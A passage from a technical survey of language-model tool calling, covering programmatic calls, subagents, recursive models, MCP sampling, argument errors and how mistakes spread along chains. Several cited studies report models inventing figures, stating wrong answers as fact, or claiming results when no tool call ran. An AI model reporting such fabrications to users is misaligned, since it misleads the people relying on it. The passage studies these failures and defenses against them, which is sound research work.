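| Project management with 75 tools | 38% fewer billed input tokens | unchanged |
| Web research (BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA) | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | about 8% higher cost | unchanged |

The difference from the worked example is probably mostly because tool results are only part of what a model reads, and because the model cannot put every call in a program. In τ²-bench, the model makes only one or two calls in sequence per turn, so there is little to condense, but it still has to write a program and Anthropic still has to start a container.

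A program suits a chain of tool calls when ordinary code can turn each result into the next argument, for example by copying an employee's identifier or adding up a column. If the next step is to decide which of ten emails contains a serious complaint, the program has to stop and return the emails to the model. This explains why Anthropic recommends programs for workflows with three or more dependent calls, but advises against them for strict sequences in which the model has to reason about each result.

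*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tests 14 models on part of BFCL, comparing tool calls written as programs with tool calls written as JSON. Eleven models did at least as well with programs as with JSON. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with programs. They often wrote the characters `\n` instead of a real line break, so programs longer than one line failed to run.

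On 52 tasks with chained calls, programs were more accurate for six models and less accurate for seven, with one tie. The test is also weak evidence of how models handle results, because its tools merely returned the arguments they received. In one task, the model had to use a circle's circumference as the side of a square. The circumference tool did not return the circumference, so the model calculated it in its own code.

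Programs had a clearer advantage when a task needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 issued all the JSON calls when a task needed up to 70, but never issued all of them when it needed 100, while its programs made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 JSON calls, so this limit does not apply to every model.

### HyperTool

The commercial services rely on models that already write good code. *HyperTool* tests whether smaller open models can learn to work this way. The model can call only one tool directly, which takes a block of Python as input. The code calls ordinary MCP tools with their usual arguments, processes the results and stores what the model will read in a variable named `result`. The model is instructed to combine predictable steps in one block, but to call tools one at a time when the next step depends on the meaning of a result or when the format of an important result is unknown.

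In one task, the model had to find the café in Singapore where the drive from one building and the walk from another would be closest in duration. One block requested both sets of travel times, calculated the difference for each café and sorted the list. The best café was a 1,812-second drive from the first building and a 1,654-second walk from the second. A model working step by step would have had to compare the raw travel times itself.

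The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 10,422 examples of this approach and tested them on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP services. They also trained the same models to use ReAct, with the same tasks and teacher model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | Finance | Code repositories | Navigation | Web search | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 17.1 | 3.6 | 17.1 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
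| Qwen3-8B, trained on ReAct | 32.5 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on HyperTool | 62.5 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 18.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 35.0 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on ReAct | 40.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HyperTool | 62.5 | 21.4 | 34.3 | 22.0 | 35.3 |

For the smaller model, ReAct training alone accounts for 11.0 points of the overall gain, and switching to programs adds another 12.4. Programs help most in finance, where much of the work is filtering and combining figures. In web search, where the model usually has to read a page before it can choose what to look for next, programs add only 2 points for the smaller model.

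Token use follows the same pattern. With programs, the smaller model used 199,000 tokens per finance task, down from 916,000, but 1,379,000 per web search task, up from 861,000. Over all tasks, it used about 15% fewer tokens.

With HyperTool, the smaller model also ran more tools per task than with ReAct (an average of 47.6 compared with 26.9), although it produced fewer calls itself (20.8). The test capped each task at 50 tool calls. If a whole block counted as one call, as the 47.6 average suggests, HyperTool could run more tools than ReAct within the cap, which may explain some of its advantage.

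### What the model no longer sees

Suppose the expenses tool fails for one employee and returns an empty list. The budget program adds the list up to zero, treats the employee as within budget and prints nothing. A model reading the 20 results itself might notice the empty list, but the program will catch it only if the model included a check, such as a line that prints the name of anyone with no expenses. The model has to write that check before it has seen any of the data.

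This seems to matter in practice, judging by HyperTool's errors. Compared with step-by-step calling, the share of failures caused by choosing the wrong tool fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share caused by execution errors fell from 22.5% to 8.2%. But the share caused by answering too early rose from 29.8% to 54.9%. Part of that rise is due to other kinds of failure becoming rarer. But early answers also became more common in absolute terms, because total failures fell by much less than the share of early answers rose. The researchers suggest that a compact, tidy result can make the model overconfident, so it skips further checks.

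A program can also repeat a mistake many times before the model sees any output, such as by sending an incorrect reminder to 20 employees. OpenAI therefore recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval. It also advises developers to make calls safe to repeat where possible, in case a program runs twice.

### Checking a program before it runs

Another safeguard is to have a model check the program before it runs. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) does this for mistakes that don't cause an error message. In one example, the program tried to exclude hotels with a pool by passing "-pool" as a preference, which the booking tool did not support. The call would have run normally without doing what the user wanted.

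RubricRefine first has a model turn the task and the tools' documentation into a list of checks. These cover whether the program uses the right tools, whether its arguments fit their definitions, whether each value comes from the task or an earlier result, and whether the output has the right form. A model then scores the program from 1 to 10 against the list and explains what failed. The model that wrote the program, normally the same one, revises it for up to five rounds. In the hotel example, the revised program requested hotels with a gym and then filtered out those with a pool.

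On M3ToolEval, a set of tasks that combine several tools, RubricRefine solved 86% on average across seven models, compared with 62% for a single attempt and 64% for general self-criticism without a list of checks. Running the program and revising it after seeing the output or error reached 74%, even though that method could try the tools first and RubricRefine could not. LeVine and colleagues explain that it revised only programs that raised an error, while most faulty programs finished without one.

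The gain was larger where more values passed between tools. For the four OpenAI models, success rose by 41 to 48 percentage points on travel planning, which takes three connected calls, but barely changed on a trade calculator, which mostly needs arithmetic. The checks also made RubricRefine slower. With GPT-4.1, it took 30 seconds per task, compared with about 3 seconds for revising after a run.

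RubricRefine depends on accurate documentation. When the researchers replaced every documented parameter name with a generic one such as `arg0`, GPT-4o's success with RubricRefine fell to 42%, below the 60% it reached without checking. The checker had treated the wrong names as requirements and changed calls that already worked. The checker also cannot predict every result, so a program can match the documentation and still add up an empty expenses list.

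### When the tool is another model

A subagent looks like any other tool to the model that starts it, which is often called the parent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, which covers the company's programming agent, describes a subagent as an isolated copy of Claude with its own context. For example, while the parent works on a new feature in a large software project, it can have a subagent trace how an existing service checks users' identities.

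By default, a subagent starts with its own instructions and the task its parent writes for it, but without the parent's conversation. If the user said earlier that the old login system must not change, the subagent receives that instruction only if the parent includes it in the task. Developers can avoid this by starting the subagent as a fork, which copies the conversation so far, but the subagent then has to process all of that text.

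Anthropic explains that a subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own context and only its final message returns to the parent, so a subagent can read dozens of files and return one paragraph. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formalises the same arrangement. A call pauses the parent's context and opens a new one for the smaller problem. When the new context returns an answer, the system deletes that context and adds only the answer to the parent's. An earlier system, in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), applied the same separation to program variables, so a child could read only the arguments its parent passed.

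Information theory sets a limit on what can come back. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to the whole task, $X$ everything the subagent found, and $M$ the message it wrote from $X$. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(Y; M) \leq I(Y; X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can therefore preserve the useful information in the findings or lose some of it, but it cannot add any. If a subagent reports that a function is "safe to remove" and omits that one test still uses it, the parent cannot recover that detail from the message.

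The inequality concerns the information available to the parent, so it doesn't show that the parent would do better with the full findings. A real model can overlook a detail buried in a long context. A summary helps if it loses less than the model would have missed in the full findings.

### Recursive language models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) combine programs with calls to other models. Their system stores a long input, such as a million-word archive, as a variable in a programming environment. At first, the main model sees only a description of the input, including its length and opening words. It writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and send pieces to another model with a question. The code stores the answers in variables, and the main model sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints.

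Because the calls come from code, a loop can start thousands of them. A parent model that writes out each subagent's task individually would run out of context long before that. For example, to count how many of 5,000 customer questions ask about a place, the program can send each question to a model for classification and then count the labels.

The researchers varied how deeply calls could nest. At depth 0, the main model could write code but could not call another model. At depth 1, it could call ordinary models, and at greater depths those models could make calls in the same way. GPT-5 called the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows scores on CodeQA (questions about code), OOLONG (a task that requires reading nearly every line of a long text) and OOLONG-Pairs (a version that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries).

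| Setting | GPT-5: CodeQA | GPT-5: OOLONG | GPT-5: Pairs | Qwen3-Coder: CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder: OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder: Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 66.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 54.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

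On CodeQA, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the context, which does not require a second model. Some of the inputs were too long for the models to read directly. On OOLONG, GPT-5 did worse with code alone than without it, and improved only when it could call another model. Classifying each line requires understanding it, and a program that can't call a model has to rely on keywords.

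Greater depth improved GPT-5's results on OOLONG-Pairs but generally worsened Qwen3-Coder's on CodeQA and OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which also affected the calls it started. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because OOLONG has 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20.

Costs were also hard to predict. On OOLONG, GPT-5 alone cost an average of $0.14 per task, compared with $0.43 at depth 1 and $1.10 at depth 2. The standard deviation at depth 2 was $3.25, about three times the average, so a few runs must have cost far more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that the cost of these calls can rise sharply, and leave the problem to future work.

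### Sampling: when a tool requests a model

In the arrangements so far, the model or its program starts the nested call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can also request one through a feature called sampling. For example, a service that searches legal documents might need a model to summarise a contract before it can return a result.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes how a service can respond to a tool call by requesting an answer from a model instead of returning a result. The request contains the text for the model, a limit on the length of the answer and, optionally, the service's own instructions and preferences about cost and speed. The harness should show this request to the user, who can edit or refuse it. The harness then runs a model of its choice, lets the user review the answer and repeats the original tool call with the answer attached. By default,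 the request includes none of the user's conversation.

The service can also offer the nested model tools. The service runs any calls the model makes and sends the results back in a new request, so one tool call can contain a model call that contains further tool calls. The specification advises both sides to limit the number of rounds. In the last round, the service can forbid further tool calls, which forces the model to answer.

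Few harnesses adopted sampling, and the July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated it. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, blames the work needed to build approval screens, model selection and tool loops. Sampling also created security risks, because a malicious service could use its requests to manipulate the model or extract private data. Sampling will stay in the specification for at least a year, but new services should call a model provider directly. That is simpler, but the service has to pay for the model, and the user can no longer review the nested call.

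### Limits on depth and cost

A subagent that can start its own subagents could continue without end, so developers set limits. According to the blog claudefa.st, Claude Code did not allow nested subagents until June 2026, when an update permitted up to five levels. Boris Cherny, Claude Code's developer, called this a starting point and said the reason for the change was context management.

A limit on depth does little to control cost if each agent can start several others. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation for another agent, gives a default depth limit of five and a default of five active subagents per agent. Those two limits alone would allow

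$$5 + 5^2 + 5^3 + 5^4 + 5^5 = 3{,}905$$

subagents at once. OpenClaw therefore also limits how many can run at the same time across the whole system. With a depth limit of two, the same calculation gives 30.

### Does a second model help?

A system with several models often uses more computation than a single model, so it may do better for that reason alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by giving the single model and the multi-model systems the same number of reasoning tokens. It tested three model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5) on questions that take several connected steps. The single model consistently matched or beat the multi-model systems. The paper attributes this to information lost when models pass messages to each other, in line with the data processing inequality.

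Results on longer practical tasks are more mixed. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), general-purpose multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and on NL2Repo Bench, which tests building software from a description. The paper suggests that splitting up the work broke the chain of dependencies between steps. SAIGE, the paper's own multi-agent method, roughly matched the single agent on those two benchmarks and had the best scores on two others, Deep Research Bench II and AgentIF-OneDay.

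The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *PACE* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues (not the group that designed LLMCompiler), which tested 260 configurations with tools on six benchmarks. Adding agents helped less when the single agent was more capable, and began to hurt once that agent could solve about 45% of the tasks alone. That threshold is an average over many designs, so it is not enough to decide whether a particular subagent is worthwhile.

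The gains Zhang and colleagues found on OOLONG are compatible with these results. Their nested calls classified separate lines of text, so each call needed little background and returned a short answer. Finding which of 300 log files mentions an order number is similar, because the parent needs only the file's name. Repairing the fault recorded in that file is less suited to splitting among subagents, because each change depends on details of the code and of earlier changes.

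## What goes wrong when one tool's output feeds the next?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a taxi to meet a colleague's flight. The assistant looks up the flight, and the booking tool then needs a pickup time, a pickup point and a destination. When the model passes the arrival time from one call to the other, it can misread the result, pick the wrong field, convert the value incorrectly, put it in the wrong argument or misjudge whether it is plausible.

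| Step | Possible mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the result | The tool lists 40 arrivals, and the model confuses flight 217 with flight 271 | The taxi meets the wrong flight |
| Pick the field | The model takes the scheduled arrival, 14:10, instead of the estimated one, 15:25 | The taxi comes 75 minutes early |
| Convert the value | The model copies a time in UTC into an argument that expects local time, an hour ahead | The taxi comes an hour early |
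| Fill the argument | The model swaps the pickup point and the destination | The taxi waits at the hotel |
| Judge plausibility | The record is from yesterday, and the model uses it anyway | The taxi meets a flight that has already landed |

If the model writes text where the booking tool expects a number, the harness can reject the call. But none of the mistakes in the table would cause an error, because each produces a well-formed booking.

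### Reading a long result

Many services return long, nested JSON records. According to *LongFuncEval* (2025), harnesses commonly add the whole response to the model's context, or shorten it once it passes a size limit. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on such responses and found that even the frontier models of the time had difficulty. The processing method changed a model's performance by 3% to 50%, and the best method depended on the size of the response and the reasoning required.

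A long result also draws the model's attention away from the user's request. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) addresses this by having the model write a short Python function that extracts the value it needs, so the rest of the result stays out of the model's context. This is a small-scale form of programmatic tool calling and has the same weakness. If the function reads the wrong field, it returns a wrong value that looks valid. A result can also contain text that the model mistakes for instructions.

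### Filling in the arguments

In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well models fill in arguments when they already know which tool to call. Their benchmark, ParamBench, has 1,022 tasks built around 81 tools for managing cloud networks. Each task supplies the instruction, the tool's schema and the results of earlier calls. The arguments are hard to fill in because they can be objects nested inside other objects, some fields are required only when another field has a certain value, and some values have to come from earlier results. A fixed rule sorts the tasks into five levels.

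| Level | Nesting within the arguments | Fields that depend on another field | Values from earlier results | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | none | none | none | 10.0% |
| L2 | up to 1 layer | none | at most one, from the top layer of a result | 19.4% |
| L3 | up to 2 layers | none | any number | 20.4% |
| L4 | up to 3 layers | at least one | any number | 25.0% |
| L5 | all remaining tasks | | | 25.2% |

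In one L5 task, a user reports slow database queries and asks for performance data from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to copy the database's identifier from an earlier result and choose three metric names that match the symptoms. It also has to convert both times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous day.

With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 filled in every argument correctly in 41.3% of the test calls and Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.5%. One wrong field fails the whole call, so in the database task, asking for one extra metric would count as a failure even if it did no harm. With partial credit for correct fields, the two models scored 80.9 and 78.5 out of 100.

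In an audit of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of the failed calls violated their schema. The rest were well formed but contained a wrong value. Constrained decoding, which forces a call to fit its schema, would therefore have prevented very few of these failures.

After some initial training, Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the tasks at level L1 and none at L5. This drop doesn't show how much harder it is to carry values between calls, because above L2 the level doesn't depend on how many values come from earlier results. Nested arguments and dependent fields could account for much of the decline. NESTFUL gives a better indication, since its tasks consist of chained calls. On single calls from those chains, Claude Opus 4.7 was fully correct 33.4% of the time without examples and 42.0% with them. Part of that improvement probably came from seeing how the benchmark writes references to earlier results.

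Yu and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict, just before the model wrote a value, whether it would be correct. The AUROC was 0.986 on ParamBench, but 0.770 for Qwen3-8B on NESTFUL. Using a probe to choose among several candidate calls raised a trained Qwen3-14B's score on ParamBench from 35.8% to 44.4%. They used probes to select a model's own answers as extra training data, which raised average accuracy across five models and seven benchmarks to 59.6%, from 51.6% with training on the labelled examples alone.

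### When a service accepts a wrong value

A model may also write a sensible value that the service doesn't recognise. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this by running calls against live commercial services. One of the services finds people by seniority and employer size. All four of the following searches returned the standard success code.

| Seniority | Company size | Records found |
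|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | not given | 160,884 |

The service uses the term `vp` and separates the two ends of a range with a comma. A search for `vice_president` returned nothing, as if companies of that size had no vice presidents. When the range was written with a hyphen, the service ignored the size filter and returned as many records as a search without one. A model is less likely to question those 160,884 records than an empty result, although most of them are for companies of the wrong size.

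The researchers looked for such silent failures by comparing three calls for each parameter: one without it, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value a model might plausibly write. If the altered value returns the same records as leaving the parameter out, the service has ignored it. They scored 219 altered values across 27 vendors, excluding those the service interpreted correctly. When the rule for valid values was in the schema in a form software can check, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 bad values produced an error. When the rule appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently.

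This contrast is good evidence for checking calls against a detailed schema, but it doesn't show that vendors who publish one handle bad values better. Every call went through Monid, an intermediary that checks calls against the schema, and Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors before the call reached the vendor. The researchers are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid.

Twelve models then wrote calls for tasks phrased in ordinary English. One parameter accepted eighteen terms for departments, but its description gave only one example, "executive". All 88 calls that used this parameter failed silently. For two parameters whose descriptions listed every allowed value, only 9 of 178 calls failed silently.

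Tests with two more vendors produced no empty results in 355 calls. One of these services takes standard language codes such as `en`, which the models already knew. The other describes a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 calls and received plausible listings for the wrong kind of car. The 88 failures therefore show that one badly described parameter can cause many calls to fail, but they don't measure how often live services fail.

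To see what the models did next, Li and colleagues fed the real results back to them for up to four turns. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The model tried another value in only 11 of these, and none of those attempts found any records. When looking for information security staff, the models tried terms such as `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the service lists these people under `it`. One model removed the filter, received 42.6 million records, and then tried another term.

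In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that there were no matches, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. In 12%, it invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". The models did not claim there were no matches when a search returned real records, so the empty results seem to have caused the false answers.

A model that invents an identifier may mistake an empty query result for evidence. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a factory's assistant about defects at the bonding station. The model, Qwen3-32B, guessed the station's identifier, and the query found no rows. The model then reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a follow-up test of 72 calls, it made up 43% of the identifiers.

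### Unusable and missing results

Models handle a failed call much better when the tool reports the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that only a tool could answer, and made every call return something unusable. When the result's status was "error", the model never misled the user. When the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", the model misled the user in 45.3% of cases, either by presenting a value as fact or by blaming a rule that did not exist. This count includes answers that repeat "[REDACTED]" as if it were an account balance, which would fool few people but might still be used as a value in a later tool call.

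*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults while the agents worked. The table shows the outcomes of 2,100 runs as percentages.

| Model | Correct | Reported the failure or gave no result | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
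| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many confident wrong answers. Incomplete data led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

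Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, to separate the effect of the data from that of the task. When the data was incomplete, agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs and explicitly refused in 16.0%. The 16.0% is well above the rate Sethi and colleagues found for reported errors, probably because these agents could look for the answer elsewhere and get it wrong.

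A model sometimes reports a result even though no tool call ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, across 13 mostly older models. No call ran in 469 of the commercial models' runs. In 462 of these, the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Anthropic's early advice to stop generation at the end of a call would have prevented this. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% when it used its own tool-calling format, so the rates depend on the harness as well as the model.

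### Three documented cases

Programmers have published several cases in which a model's usual behaviour did not fit the tools it was given. Each case below comes from a single author.

Ronacher found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, added invented fields such as `requireUnique` and `matchCase` to file edits. None of the older Claude models had this problem. The tool takes a list of edits, each with the old and new text. The harness rejected the calls because of the extra fields and asked the model to try again.

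Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in a harness like Claude Code, which repairs many malformed calls and removes unknown fields. A model could then earn its reward despite such mistakes, so training would do little to remove them. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because Anthropic does not publish its training. The case shows that a newer model can be worse at one schema, but not that newer models are worse at calling tools. Ronacher could not reproduce the failure with a fresh request, only with another user's long transcripts. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate.

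For *In harmony with gpt-oss*, Mavrin (2026) examined public logs of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a set of software-repair tasks. The model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness did not define it. The name comes from Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, where `apply_patch` is the editing tool. When Mavrin supplied the tool, the failure disappeared.

Mavrin also rebuilt the message format that OpenAI had used in training. With that format and the familiar tools, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on the repair tasks, almost the same as OpenAI's published 60.7%. The experiment changed the tools and the format together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the figure of 860, because Mavrin doesn't report how many calls the model made in total. But the case shows that a model can keep calling a tool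 it knows from training, and that a poor score may partly reflect the harness.

The third case comes from a working business system. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a trial at the software company Funnel that randomly assigned tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. In two runs, GLM-5.2 repeated a successful database query 113 and 254 times. In one of these, it kept running the same query to get more data from a tool that shows only a 20-row preview. No call failed, so a harness that checked only for errors would not have detected the repetition.

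On average, GLM-5.2 made 19 calls per task and Opus made 11. Each GLM-5.2 response took less than half as long as one from Opus, but its tasks took 14% longer overall. Some of the saved instructions also named database tables that did not exist, and Opus handled most of these problems. The two runs are extreme examples, and Catovic does not report how common such loops were, but other evidence suggests that milder repetition is widespread. Catovic saw similar tendencies in Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 27B, and *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, found that weaker models often fell into loops of similar calls.

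### How an early error spreads

Gurram measured the effect of a single wrong argument by running the same task twice. In one run, software intercepted the model's first call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. In that example, the model received the weather for Manchester and continued the task. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%.

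That average includes many runs in which the model made no call or a malformed one, so there was no working call to corrupt. When the altered call ran cleanly, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models failed 186 of the 277 tasks in this group that they had solved without the altered argument, so they recovered in at most a third. In many of the failures, the model never repeated the call with the right value. The models were older, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and newer ones may recover more often.

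The scoring method can hide this effect. The measured increase was only 2.5 percentage points when three language models judged the same pairs against a short description of each task. A description such as "weather analysis for London" doesn't include enough information to check whether the temperature came from the right call.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* separates the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a longer context. Each tool returns a number, and whether that number is odd or even determines which tool to call next. At each depth $t$, the study measures the share of correct calls when the history is error-free, $p_t$, and when the model continues from its own history, $g_t$. The share of accuracy lost to earlier mistakes is then

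$$L_t = 1 - \frac{g_t}{p_t}.$$

At depth 6, Llama-3.1-8B made 57.2% of calls correctly with an error-free history but only 17.9% with its own history, a relative loss of $L_6 \approx 0.69$. The loss was almost the same for ALLaM-2-7B, another small model, but only 0.19 for Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps.

Much of these losses came from the small models still following the rule after a mistake, but applying it to a wrong number. The tools use hidden constants, so a model that has called the wrong one cannot work out the value it should have had. None of the 580 incorrect steps with a later step led back to the correct sequence, but under the original scoring even a model good at correcting itself would almost certainly have scored zero. The study therefore rescored each call by whether it followed from the value the model had. By this measure, an earlier error reduced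 accuracy by about 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for ALLaM-2-7B.

Other studies look at whether models correct mistakes they can see. *SciAgentGym* defines the recovery rate as the chance that a correct action immediately follows a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 40% at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. There is no clear trend, and the variation may partly reflect small numbers of mistakes at each stage. *PruneTIR* (2026) found that a model that doesn't fix a faulty call within a few turns is likely to remain stuck, however many more turns it gets.

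In both *PruneTIR* and *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long practical tasks, runs with more faulty calls tended to fail. This correlation may overstate the harm the errors do, because difficult tasks cause both more faulty calls and more wrong answers.

The mathematical analysis in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It predicts that distortion grows steadily with the number of calls, and that checking against the original information roughly every nine steps is enough to control it. That interval may suit a gradual loss of detail, but it is too long if the first call looked up the wrong city.

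### Error messages and retries

When a call fails visibly, the right response depends on the cause. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), the model should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the arguments if they were bad, and stop and tell the user if access was denied. Models often fail to make these distinctions. After a temporary fault, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

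On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, adding a new user turn that repeated the error and explained what to do raised success after visible errors. The gain was 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for larger ones. The added turn made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state of longer tasks. The software had to infer the type of fault from the wording of the error, and it gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. Software given the exact fault did 17 to 19 points better still, so it probably helps if tools' error messages identify what went wrong.

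The failed call should also stay in the history. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped 95% of the time after an error it could not fix. This fell to 2% when the software removed the failed call and put the note in the earlier user message. The model always stopped when the software kept the call and put the note in a new turn.

Retrying is safe for a search but not for a payment, which may have gone through even though the confirmation timed out. Woo and colleagues recommend retrying only calls that change nothing, are safe to repeat or are protected against duplicates. Otherwise the harness should first check whether the original call succeeded.

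### Checking intermediate values

Silent failures produce no error message, so catching them requires checking the values themselves. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. The code checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in any tool result, and recalculated sums and averages. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

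The monitor helped much less with incomplete data, where confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the agent receives only half the rows, their sum is still consistent with the data it has, so the monitor would need the expected number of rows to catch the mistake. Telling the models never to invent values didn't help with incomplete data, although it reduced confident wrong answers overall to 13.7%. Written reasoning seems to provide some protection, since removing it raised confident wrong answers to 25.6%.

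Sethi and colleagues had more success when they told the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. Misleading answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. In a chain, the harness could stop before the next call if the model wrote "FAILED". But every result in the test was unusable, so the figures don't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a usable one.

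When a filtered search returns nothing, Li and colleagues suggest repeating it without the filter. If records then appear, the model should check whether the filter value is wrong before concluding that nothing matches. It must not present the unfiltered records as the answer.

### Limits and clearer descriptions

A harness can prevent runaway loops by comparing each call with earlier ones and capping the total number of calls, and Catovic recommends both. The comparison needs exceptions, because an assistant may have good reason to repeat a call while waiting for a file to finish processing. A useful limit would therefore depend on whether the results are changing as well as on the number of calls.

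Clearer tool descriptions can prevent some of these failures. Catovic advises developers to state whether a result is complete or only a preview, and to explain how to get the remaining pages. When Li and colleagues put the accepted department names into the schema as a fixed list, silent failures fell from 88 of 88 calls to 0 of 89. The list also made errors easier to fix. When Monid rejected a value, its error message included the parameter's name and the allowed values, while the vendors' own messages indicated only that the input was invalid.

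Shorter schemas can help too. When the people-search tool's schema listed all twenty parameters, two models in every call filled in a field whose value they could not know, such as the marker for the next page of results. When the schema listed only the three relevant parameters, the models used exactly those three.

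## How does accuracy change as chains get deeper?

Any of these mistakes can happen at any call, so a longer chain gives a model more chances to fail. The simplest estimate assumes that each of $n$ calls succeeds with probability $p$, that the calls succeed or fail independently, and that one failure ruins the result. The chain then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{chain}) = p^n.$$

A model that gets 95% of its calls right would complete about 60% of ten-call chains, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and about 36% of twenty-call chains. To complete 90% of twenty-call chains, it would have to get about 99.5% of its calls right.

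### Why real chains depart from the formula

The formula fits best when nothing corrects a wrong value, as in Zhang and colleagues' chains of Python functions. An agent that reads its results can sometimes repair a mistake. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors, each step succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)r$. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.5$, the probability of success is 0.975 for each step and about 78% for a ten-step chain.

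Failures are also not independent. Some tasks are harder than others, so failures cluster in those tasks and spoil fewer chains than the same number spread evenly would. Suppose a model gets every call right on half of its tasks and 90% of calls right on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes $(1 + 0.9^{10})/2 \approx 67\%$ of ten-call chains.

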